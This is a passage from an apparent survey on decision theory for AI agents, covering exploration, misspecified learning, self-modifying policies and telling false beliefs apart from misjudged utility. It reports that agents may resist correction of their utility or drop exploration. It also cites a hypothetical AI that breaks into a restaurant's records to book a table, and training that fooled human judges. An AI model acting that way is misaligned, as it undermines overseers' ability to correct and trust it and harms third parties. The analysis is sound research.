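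This gain is an average over the owner's own probabilities. If the true risk is 0.001, watching 200 machines raises the owner's expected value by 9.0. If it is 0.01, watching lowers the expected value by 4.0, because there is a 13 per cent chance that none breaks and the owner wrongly switches to hard running. Good's theorem rules out an expected loss under the agent's own probabilities, but the evidence can still mislead the agent.

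According to Skyrms, the theorem assumes that the agent expects to update its beliefs correctly and act on them, and that the observation leaves the decision itself unchanged. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates the second assumption, because the test uses up the match. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news of having chosen it would be. An agent following this theory may refuse a free observation because it foresees that looking would lead it to a choice that is bad news.

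### Actions the agent never tries

Merging concerns only what the agent observes, which depends on what it does. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull. Another gives either 0.8 every time or nothing, and the agent assigns the better possibility a probability of 1 per cent. A single pull would reveal which is true. At γ = 0.99, the agent would gain 30 from that pull if the lever is good and lose 0.5 if it isn't. The expected gain is 0.30 and the expected loss is 0.495, so the agent never pulls it. If the lever is good, the agent loses 30 out of a possible 100, even though all its forecasts about the lever it does pull are correct.

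The agent would have tried the lever if it had assigned the better possibility a probability above 1.6 per cent. At γ = 0.9, that probability would have had to exceed 14 per cent. A longer horizon makes a given false belief more harmful, but it also gives the agent more reason to test that belief.

Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe a monopolist who can charge a low or a high price. If the monopolist always charges the low price, they may believe that nobody would buy at the high price, and sales at the low price will never contradict this. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases by considering only beliefs that a decision-maker would still hold after occasional experiments.

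### Tests that can't be undone

Experiments don't help if the test destroys what the agent wanted to learn about. Suppose the owner who thinks the two risks equally likely now has no other machines to watch. Running the only machine hard would provide evidence, but if the risk is 0.01, doing so for 100 days would destroy it with probability 63 per cent. A breakdown would be the clearest evidence, but it would leave the owner with no decision to make. The owner's best plan is never to run the machine hard. If the risk is really 0.001, the owner loses 11.0 and never finds out, despite having reasoned correctly.

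### A prior that punishes curiosity

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate and maximises expected discounted reward. AIXI therefore starts with some probability on the true environment, provided that environment is computable. Yet for any computable policy, however bad, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a small share ε of V_max from doing so.

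The construction adds one environment to an ordinary mixture of all the others. The added environment matches the mixture's predictions while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It has prior weight 1 to the mixture's ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent gives the added environment a probability of about 95 per cent, so it values any departure at less than 5 per cent of V_max. That probability never changes while the agent follows the policy, because the added environment and the mixture predict the same observations. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

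They argue that nothing in the definition of AIXI excludes such a prior and that its effects don't wear off, though they don't claim that a sensible person would choose it. In pure prediction, the starting prior matters less and less as observations accumulate, but an agent that chooses its own observations can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than expected value would justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An agent with the prior above would soon draw an environment without the punishment, depart from the policy and discover that nothing terrible happens. But the same method would lead the owner of the only machine to run it hard sooner or later. Whether forced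 exploration helps depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the agent doesn't know if it can.

### When every model considered is wrong

Ignorance can also last when the agent tries everything, if the truth is not among the models it considers. Esponda and Pouzo show that if such an agent's behaviour settles down, its beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit the data this behaviour produces. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, and weight each situation by how often the agent meets it. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent follows a policy that is optimal given its beliefs, which in turn best fit the data produced by that policy. They prove that such an equilibrium exists when states and actions are finite and some technical conditions hold. Anderson, Duanmu and Ghosh (2022), in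 *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend this result to many problems with infinitely many states.

Beliefs may never settle. For example, someone who repeatedly flips a fair coin, but is sure that it lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, will never settle on one of the two, because both fit the flips equally well.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are most common when jobs are scarce. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely in every period. In good times, the chance of a layoff is 2 per cent and an unemployed worker's chance of an offer is 80 per cent. In bad times, the chances are 18 and 20 per cent. The average chance of an offer is 50 per cent, but right after a layoff it is only 26 per cent. The worker combines both kinds of experience into one estimate. If wages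 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the estimate settles at about 44 per cent, and the worker accepts any wage above 0.48, although the best threshold is 0.51.

Pessimism also reinforces itself here. A less selective worker spends more time employed, so more of what they learn about offers comes from the periods right after layoffs, which makes them more pessimistic still. The loss in this example is only about 0.1 per cent, because value is nearly flat around the best threshold, but more experience of the same kind won't reduce it.

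Esponda and Pouzo also say that experimentation can have negative value. This is consistent with Good's theorem because they compare an agent that expects to learn with one that plans as if its beliefs will never change. In their example, an option costs 1/3 and leads to a bet that pays 3 or nothing. An agent that holds its beliefs fixed at one half values the bet at 1.5. But the option's outcome always reveals that the bet will pay nothing, and an agent that foresees this takes a safe 2/3 instead. The first agent prefers the option only because it overlooks what it will learn.

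### Paying to find out

How much should an agent give up to test beliefs that its usual behaviour doesn't test? Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study an operator who plans with a simulator fitted to old data, though the real system may have since changed. A shop that sells out learns that customers wanted everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more.

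The loss from never trying another action can provably grow with the square of the time. Suppose the usual action always pays the same, and another action starts out paying 0.1 less but improves by 0.001 with every step the operator spends on the usual one. Their payoffs are equal after 100 steps. The best plan switches halfway between that point and the end, since switching later brings a larger gain per step but leaves fewer steps. Without discounting, an operator who never switches loses at least 10 over 300 steps and at least 40 over 500. Refitting the simulator to new data doesn't help, because the data contain nothing about the other action.

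Checking whether an untested action's results have changed also loses value. Until the operator takes the action, the records are the same whether or not its results have changed. To detect a change 80 per cent of the time, with false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time, the operator must therefore try the action with a probability of at least 75 per cent, even if nothing has changed. If one trial loses a given amount of value, the expected loss is at least 75 per cent of that amount.

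Parikh and colleagues compared several strategies in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The table covers the cases where overstocking was expensive. The first column of results shows cases where demand rose at many machines in a way that sales records didn't show. Its figures are medians over five speeds of change. All figures in the table are relative to following the old simulator's policy.

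| Strategy | Demand rose unseen | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned experiments on some machines | +72% | about 2% below refitting |
| Refitting the simulator to ordinary sales | +51% | – |
| Thompson sampling on all machines | +50% | −87% to −96% |
| Optimistic exploration on all machines | +35% | −16% to −30% |

The comparison somewhat favours the planned experiments, because Parikh and colleagues tuned them on some of the test cases in each group but used one setting throughout for the two exploring strategies. Still, the losses from exploring everywhere when nothing had changed are too large to ignore.

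Refitting does well here even though ordinary sales contain no data on larger orders. This version of the simulator assumes that demand at every order size depends on the same mixture of low, middling and high demand, so it can estimate the mixture from the orders the operator does place. An agent can learn about actions it never tries if its model correctly links them to actions it does try. If the link is wrong, the agent is in the same position as the worker who misjudges the job market.

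### What counts as evidence about utility

Evidence changes an agent's beliefs when rival hypotheses predict different observations. Suppose the owner wonders whether a gentle day is worth 0.8 or 0.4. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about breakdowns and everything else that happens to the machine, so no experiment on it would change the owner's odds. In the example with the levers, one pull would have been enough to settle the question.

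Many learning agents, including AIXI, receive their reward as an observation. Such an agent may be wrong about how much reward an action brings, which is a factual error that experience can correct. But the agent can't learn whether the reward measures the right thing by collecting more of it.

An agent can learn about utility if it assumes that something it observes depends on the correct utility. Dragan describes a robot that enters a room to clean it and finds a house of cards. If the robot assumes that people keep their rooms roughly as they like them, it can treat the cards still standing as evidence that somebody cares about them. Without that assumption, it has no basis for this inference.

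A person's choices and corrections can serve in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this in 2016 as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot tries to maximise this reward, so it has a reason to watch the person, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

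Suppose a robot runs the machine and knows that the risk is 0.01, but thinks a gentle day is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.4. Gentle running is then worth 60 on average and hard running 50.3, so the robot runs the machine gently. Now suppose the robot first spends a morning watching the owner, who knows the correct utility but makes the wrong choice one morning in ten. If the owner runs the machine gently, the robot becomes 90 per cent sure that a gentle day is worth 0.8 and runs it gently. If the owner runs it hard, the robot becomes 90 per cent sure of 0.4 and runs it hard. Watching for one morning raises the robot's expected value from 60 to 63.1. Good's theorem applies here too, with the owner's choice as the free information.

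### Learning the wrong utility from a person

The robot can draw the wrong conclusions if its model of the owner is wrong. Suppose a gentle day is worth 0.8, but the owner mistakenly believes the risk is 0.001 and therefore runs the machine hard every morning. The robot assumes that the owner knows the risk and chooses wrongly one morning in ten. After three mornings, it gives odds of 729 to 1 that a gentle day is worth only 0.4. It therefore runs the machine hard and gets 50.3 instead of 80. If it had never watched the owner, it would have run the machine gently and lost nothing.

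More observations make the robot more confident but no more accurate. Like the worker, the robot is a misspecified learner, and its best-fitting model represents the owner's false belief as a utility. The robot could allow for the owner misjudging the risk, but the owner's choices would then be weaker evidence of the owner's utility, since a false belief would explain them too.

People also judge results that they can only partly see. Dragan describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the restaurant's records and replaces another customer's name. The user sees only the reservation and approves, so the system learns that this is what the user wanted. Dragan also mentions an experiment on tasks where the correct reward was known. Training on human feedback made the system's results look better to the human judges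 while its actual performance got worse.

### By the agent's own lights

An agent that is certain of its utility has a reason to correct its beliefs but no such reason to correct its utility. Write V_u(π) for the value of policy π according to utility u, and π_u for the policy that is best according to u. If someone changes the agent's utility from u to u′, it will follow π_u′ from then on. Judged by the utility it has now, the change is worth

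V_u(π_u′) − V_u(π_u) ≤ 0

because no policy does better than π_u according to u. By Good's theorem, free information about facts is worth at least zero by the same standard. Even an agent that is certain of its facts expects to lose nothing by checking them.

Suppose an owner is certain that a gentle day is worth 0.4, when it is really worth 0.8, and thinks breakdown risks of 0.01 and 0.05 are equally likely. Gentle running is worth 40 by this owner's utility, and hard running is worth 33.5 on average. Learning the risk would raise the expected value to 45.1, so the information is worth 5.1 to the owner. If the risk turns out to be 0.01, the owner runs the machine hard and expects 50.3. Correcting the owner's utility would then make the owner switch back to gentle running, which is worth only 40 by the present utility, so the owner would give up as much as 10.3 to prevent the correction.

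Measured by the correct utility, the owner got 80 before learning the risk, by running the machine gently. Learning the risk, which the owner valued at 5.1, reduced this to 50.3. Correcting the owner's utility would restore it to 80, but the owner would pay to avoid that correction.

Knowing what people want doesn't correct an agent's misjudged utility. Dragan says that years ago she worried that a robot wouldn't understand that it should leave a house of cards alone. Current language models have this knowledge, but she now worries that it may not affect what a system optimises. An agent with a fixed utility uses other people's wishes only as facts that help it predict what they will do.

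The robot that watched the owner was different because its utility referred to the owner's. It was certain that it should maximise the owner's utility, and uncertain only about what that was. This turns a question about utility into a question of fact, so Good's theorem applies and the robot has reason to accept correction. But its aim of serving this owner is as fixed as any other utility. Judged by its own utility, the robot gains from learning that the owner has misjudged the risk of a breakdown, but not from being changed to serve somebody else.

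## Does the loss grow when an agent can change its own policy?

Some agents can change how they will make decisions later. For example, a firm can replace its managers, and a program with access to its own code can rewrite it. If the agent optimises perfectly, this ability does not increase the loss it can suffer from a wrong belief, utility or discount factor. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the possible loss can grow exponentially, though this is due as much to discounting as to self-change.

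### Choosing tomorrow's policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) split each action into two parts. One part affects the world, such as running the machine hard, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action, including the policy to follow after that. An agent that always selects its current policy never changes it. Learning doesn't count as a change, because a policy bases each action on the whole history and so already specifies how to act on whatever the agent might learn.

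In this model, an agent can change its policy without penalty or side effects. The agent's beliefs and utility depend on what happens in the world, not on which policies it has named, a condition that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence.

How an agent uses the ability to change its own policy depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the machine's owner leaves a note every evening with the rule for the next day. An owner who judges tomorrow by tomorrow's utility can adopt a utility of 1 for every day and then expect 100, even with a broken machine. An owner who doesn't realise that anyone will follow the note has no reason to prefer one note to another, and may leave a disastrous one. The safe owner predicts what each note will lead to and judges the result by the present utility. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent realistic.

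If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy provably also acts optimally by the original utility. Suppose today's policy is optimal but selects a successor policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so selecting a better successor would have raised today's expected value. This contradicts the assumption that today's policy is optimal. The same argument applies to each later step. It covers only situations that the agent can reach through its own choices, so if the agent never runs the machine hard, a later policy may still contain absurd instructions for what to do after a hard day.

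Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an earlier version of this result, for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

Tětek and colleagues derive the result again, but only "almost surely", and they say the stronger version has an easy counterexample. A counterexample would need an observation to which the agent gives probability zero, and both papers exclude such beliefs. The exclusion matters because an owner who is certain that a flood is impossible expects to lose nothing from a note with instructions to wreck the machine after a flood.

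### Why wrong knowledge gets no worse

An agent with a false belief, a misjudged utility or too low a discount factor can still optimise perfectly, in the sense that every policy it adopts is optimal according to its wrong knowledge. Tětek and colleagues conclude that, at any later step, such an agent can lose no more than one that cannot change itself. For instance, the owner who underestimates the risk of a breakdown leaves a note to run the machine hard and loses the same 29.7 as before.

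For the impatient agent, this depends on exponential discounting. If each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor, the plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow, so the agent has no reason to overrule its own later choices.

The theorem compares the agent with another perfect optimiser, so it doesn't cover a realistic agent whose designers made it explore. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may replace itself with one that doesn't explore, since exploring lowers its expected utility. It may similarly stop learning about its utility. An ignorant agent that can stop itself from exploring and learning may therefore lose more than one that can't.

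The theorem also requires the agent to know exactly what each successor would do. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, which changes its later behaviour just as new code would. If the rover didn't foresee the damage, it would have a false belief about itself, and the result covers only false beliefs about the outside world. One false belief of this kind can be enough to lose everything even if the agent is right about everything else, as with the owner who thought the notes had no effect.

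### When choices are slightly imperfect

Now suppose that the agent doesn't quite optimise. Judged at step 1, its first policy and all the successors that follow from it are together worth at most ε less than the best. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, valued at step t, is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

To see why, let δ be the expected loss at step t. An agent that behaved identically until step t and optimally from then on would gain γ^(t−1) · δ in value measured at step 1. This gain can't exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). Like any loss, δ is also at most V_max.

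For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound grows as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 230 | 10 |
| 300 | 20 |
| 400 | 55 |
| 460 | 100 |

The possible loss doubles every 69 steps, and after about 460 steps the guarantee no longer limits it. Making the initial ε ten times smaller delays this by only 229 steps. Under heavier discounting, the guarantee fails sooner. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts within 1 per cent of V_max has no guarantee after about 45 steps.

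Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can nearly reach the bound. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 0. Each policy in a long series specifies the next, and the first 459 policies choose the good action while all later ones choose the bad one. At step 1 this series is worth 99.0 out of a possible 100, so the agent is within 1 of the best. At step 400 its loss is 54.7, and from step 460 it is the full 100.

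The bound limits only the average loss. An agent can lose nearly everything at the second step if this happens rarely enough. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it could adopt a successor that earns nothing after a first observation with probability 0.01. This reduces its value by 99 in one case out of 100, which is an expected loss of 0.99. (Tětek and colleagues give this example with the rare and the common observation swapped, and in that form the agent would lose far more than ε.)

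### A loss that is small from a distance

Discounted to step 1, a loss of 100 at step 460 counts as only about 1. If the discount factor stands for a chance of stopping, this weighting is right, because the process has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching that step. But Tětek and colleagues suspect that designers would often use discounting because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute. In that case, the people alive at step 460 lose everything, and their loss matters as much as one at step 1. In slides about the paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives.

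A perfect optimiser with the same discount factor doesn't deteriorate, so discounting alone doesn't cause the decline. Some imperfect optimisers don't deteriorate either. For example, an agent that loses 0.01 at every step also starts within 1 of the best, and its loss is still 1 at step 460. The worst case arises when the agent makes all its mistakes late, when they hardly affect the value at step 1.

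The loss can also grow when the agent never changes its policy. Economists met the same problem in game theory, where an approximate equilibrium lets each player fall short of their best response by up to ε. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) distinguishes between measuring this shortfall from the start of the game and measuring it when the player acts. In one of its examples, a single player chooses between L and R in every period. L continues the game with a payoff of 0, and R ends it with a payoff of −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fixed plan to choose L 459 times and then R has a shortfall of only 0.0099 measured from the start, but a shortfall of 1 measured when the player chooses R.

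Tětek and colleagues in effect assume that an agent that cannot change its own policy stays within ε of the best at every step, but they require this of a self-changing agent only at step 1. Their results for the two agents differ because of this assumption. If every successor of a self-changing agent is within ε of the best when it takes over, the self-changing agent also loses at most ε.

There is still a good reason to treat the two agents differently. Suppose an agent can compare plans only to within 1. At step 1, it won't notice a flaw that will reduce value by 100 at step 460. If it keeps its way of choosing, it will compare its plans again at step 460, when the flaw is a hundred times the smallest difference it can detect. If it has meanwhile adopted a successor that doesn't make this comparison, nothing in the agent will detect the flaw.

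### All four failings together

Tětek and colleagues combine their results in one theorem about an agent with a false belief, a misjudged utility, too low a discount factor and imperfect choices. The agent's expected loss at step t is at most the sum of four amounts, one for each flaw. The amounts for belief, utility and discounting are the bounds already given and don't change with time. The amount for imperfect choices grows exponentially with time if the agent can change itself and otherwise stays at ε. Tětek and colleagues add that when γ is at least 1/2, some agent loses at least an eighth of that sum.

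The sum can be too low to be a valid guarantee for an impatient agent with false beliefs, as the two-job example showed. Another problem remains even when the discount factor is correct, because the theorem concerns the average loss over what really happens, but the proof for imperfect choices uses the average over what the agent expects to happen.

Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, but the agent believes the probability is 1 in a million. The agent earns 1 at every step until the alarm, then adopts a successor that earns nothing, although it could have gone on earning 1. By its own beliefs, this plan is only about 0.01 worse than the best plan. By step 460, however, there is a 37 per cent chance that the alarm has sounded, and the agent's expected loss at that point is more than 40, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 19. The bound holds if we average over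 the agent's own expectations, but then we learn little from it about an agent whose expectations are wrong.

So false beliefs can make the decline of an imperfect optimiser much worse. A perfect optimiser with the same false belief would lose nothing here, because it would choose a successor that acts well even after an alarm it considers very unlikely.

### How much the assumptions matter

The model lets the agent adopt almost any policy at any time without penalty. For perfect optimisers, this assumption makes the result stronger, since an agent with fewer options also has fewer ways to harm itself. For imperfect optimisers, it may exaggerate the danger. Tětek and colleagues reply that in a complicated world, an agent with limited means could still eventually make almost any change. Assuming that self-change carries no penalty also excludes some good reasons for it, such as making the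 same decisions faster.

Outside correction would keep the bound much lower. If someone restored the agent to within 1 of the best every 100 steps, the bound at γ = 0.99 would never exceed 2.7. Tětek and colleagues leave correction out because nobody has a reliable way to make a capable agent accept it.

The strict limit on errors also excludes agents that occasionally make large errors. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to change itself, but note that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

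The hardest assumption to remove is that the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than its environment and can't hold a full model of it, so the true model is not among the hypotheses it considers. The agent is also made of the same kind of parts as its environment, so it is hard even to define which of its actions count as self-modification. Modification-independence is then doubtful, because rebuilding a part of the agent also changes the world.

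### Later work

Little work seems to discuss the exponential bound directly. The survey *Rationality in current era* (2022) repeats the result without examining it. More recent work reaches a related conclusion from the limits of data instead of discounting.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that can change the set of models it chooses from. In one example, the learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. If utility rewards a closer fit to the data, every increase in degree can look like an improvement. But with no limit on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any labels, including random ones, so a good fit no longer shows that it will predict well.

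Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible source of data is preserved if and only if the full set of models the agent could ever reach has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Their theorems assume independent examples from a fixed source, so they don't cover an agent whose actions influence what it sees.

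*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to outside correction. If an agent's changes expand its capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new situations. Periodic correction would then protect less than one would expect from the figure of 2.7, because the people making the corrections could no longer reliably restore the agent.

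*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes that every change an agent makes to itself should have to pass a statistical test that remains valid however often one applies it. Many theorems about learning assume that the tasks and the evaluator don't depend on the learner. Those theorems no longer apply once an agent changes itself in ways that affect the tasks or the evaluator, though their conclusions may still hold. Testing each change, instead of checking only once at the start, could reveal a flaw later even if the loss it causes at step 1 is negligible.

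## Can ignorance and misjudged utility be told apart?

An observer who sees only an agent's choices often can't tell whether the agent has a false belief or a misjudged utility, because both can lead to the same choices. To tell them apart, the observer has to make a further assumption, such as that the agent believes what people tell it or reports its expectations honestly. The two may not always be distinct, since on some accounts a misjudged utility is itself a kind of ignorance.

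### One bet, two explanations

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines someone who wants to predict an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, but considers this such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won if it happened. Her bets are therefore weak evidence of her beliefs.

In a milder version, the candidate's chance of winning is 80 per cent, and the expert knows it. A ticket costs 50 and pays 100 if he wins. For someone who values money equally whoever wins, the expected gain is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50, or 30. But money would be only a fifth as useful to the expert if he won as if he lost. Her expected gain in utility is 0.8 × 50 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so she refuses the ticket. An observer who assumes that money is always worth the same to her will conclude that she expects the candidate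 to lose.

She would pay at most 44.4 for the ticket. Someone who values money equally whether the candidate wins or loses, and puts the candidate's chance at 44.4 per cent, would pay the same. The two would also agree about every other bet on the election, even though she has an unusual utility and the other person has a false belief.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general form of the problem. Let μ(s) be the probability the agent gives to state s, and let u_s(q) be the utility of outcome q in that state. Take any other belief μ̃ that gives every state a positive probability, and rescale the utility to match:

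ũ_s(q) = u_s(q) · μ(s)/μ̃(s)

Probability times utility is then unchanged in every state, so each bet's expected utility is unchanged too. Even a complete record of the agent's choices among bets would fit both pairs.

Economists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. The usual method of inferring beliefs from bets, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti began and Leonard Savage put in its definitive form, assumes that utility is the same in all states. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that this assumption is a tacit convention that doesn't follow from the axioms, so the resulting probabilities may not be what the agent believes. According to Tsakas, Savage told Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was serious, but that he would put up with it for want of anything better.

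The convention can even give two different probabilities for the same choices. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated this with currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first case and getting a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the agent must think them equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between getting 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If a yen, rather than a dollar, has the same utility in both cases, the agent must think the first case has a probability of 0.6.

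Some choices do show that utility can't be the same in all states. In another of Baccelli's examples, Mr Smith's wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and an amount of money x will be worth √x to him instead of x. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. If his utility didn't depend on the state, the size of the prize couldn't affect which event he bets on. An observer who notices the reversal knows that the usual method has failed, but nothing in the election expert's choices reveals the failure.

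### When the agent may also reason badly

The same ambiguity affects the machine's owner, who runs it hard whenever they value a gentle day at less than 1/(1+99p), where p is now the risk they believe in. An owner who believes the risk is 0.001 and values a gentle day at 0.8 runs the machine hard, and so does one who knows the true risk of 0.01 but values a gentle day at only 0.4.

So far, the observer could assume that the owner makes the best choice according to their own beliefs and utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. Even an observer who knows the person's whole policy can't rule out any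 reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, several absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. For the machine's owner, these would be:

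- The owner wants nothing and runs the machine this way regardless.
- The owner wants only to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and does it.
- The owner hates exactly what they are doing, and always picks the action they like least.

Any sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite but plans as if they wanted the original goal, and so behaves in exactly the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support this with informal arguments, for example that a sensible explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

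The proofs depend on what counts as a reasonable language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But designing it would require already knowing which explanation is sensible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a planner without restrictions can behave differently in each. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

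### Telling the agent the facts

We can distinguish ignorance from misjudged utility by telling the owner that the risk is 0.01, assuming they believe us and choose well given their own beliefs and values. An owner who underestimated the risk will switch to gentle running, while one who undervalues gentle days will carry on as before.

The test's result can mislead in both directions. An owner who believes the risk is 0.004 and values a gentle day at 0.7 runs the machine hard, then switches to running it gently after learning the true risk. This owner had a false belief, but their utility is also off by 0.1, which the test doesn't reveal. Another owner may have the correct utility but wrongly believe that somebody will repair the machine for free. Telling this owner the true risk doesn't change their behaviour, so they look like someone with a misjudged utility. To conclude that an agent's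 utility is at fault, one has to rule out every other false belief that could explain its behaviour.

Tsakas describes a 2019 method by Lu that systematically infers an agent's beliefs from how its choices respond to new information. The method relies on choices that vary at random, so it may need a lot of data.

### Changing the situation

An observer can also test the agent in a situation where the belief in question doesn't matter. Suppose the observer offers the machine's owner a bonus for each day of gentle use and raises it until the owner switches. The observer does this once under the usual conditions and once with free repairs guaranteed every night.

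| | Believes in a risk of 0.001, values a gentle day at 0.8 | Believes in a risk of 0.01, values a gentle day at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed without repairs | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Bonus needed with repairs | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without repairs, the two owners switch at almost the same bonus. With repairs, they lose nothing in a breakdown, so the bonus has to make up only the difference between a hard day and a gentle one. The bonus at which each owner switches therefore shows what a gentle day is worth to them, and the observer can then use the first row to calculate the risk each believes in.

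The calculation assumes that the observer knows how the owner discounts. Suppose an owner has true beliefs but plans with a discount factor of 0.95. Without repairs, this owner switches when a gentle day, including the bonus, is worth 0.84. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the owner believes the risk is about 0.002, mistaking impatience for ignorance. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume exponential discounting, and experiments confirm that a wrong model of how the agent chooses can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

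Much of the work on varied situations tries only to find the reward of an agent whose beliefs are true and whose choices are optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguities that affect no choice, such as the scale of the reward, from those an experimenter can remove by changing the environment, such as by rearranging a maze. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a class of linear problems, observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can determine the reward. Neither result by itself shows how to tell a false belief from a misjudged utility.

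Tsakas designed his own method for that purpose. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. But suppose he is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his state of health is settled, she doesn't care which he received. If she bets on whether he got the drug, and the bet counts only if he recovers, the value of money no longer distorts her answer. She can also make a similar bet that counts only if he stays paralysed.

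Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 0.5, and it is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by her probability r that he recovers:

0.8 · r + 0.4 · (1−r) = 0.5

So r is 0.25, and she gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering on the placebo, without the drug. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an implausible assumption with a more defensible one. Here the more defensible assumption is that she does not care about the treatment itself, which would be false if, say, the drug had lasting side effects.

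An observer can also ask the agent about hypothetical cases. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both beliefs and utilities by adding the agent's preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities. Asked to suppose various odds, the election expert would say that the ticket is worth buying only if the candidate's chance is above 83 per cent. Her answer shows how little she values money if he wins. Combined with the 44.4 she would actually pay, it implies that she really believes his chance is 80 per cent. But nobody can make her choose under odds she doesn't believe in, so the observer has to rely on what she says. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way.

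The ambiguity arises partly from expected utility theory, in which probability and utility affect choices only through their product. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that under many other theories of choice, beliefs and state-dependent utilities can often be identified uniquely.

### Asking the agent what it expects

An agent that can talk can simply tell us its probabilities, but they may not be the ones it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a way to check this for language models without assuming any particular utility. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probabilities are the model's real beliefs, two things should hold:

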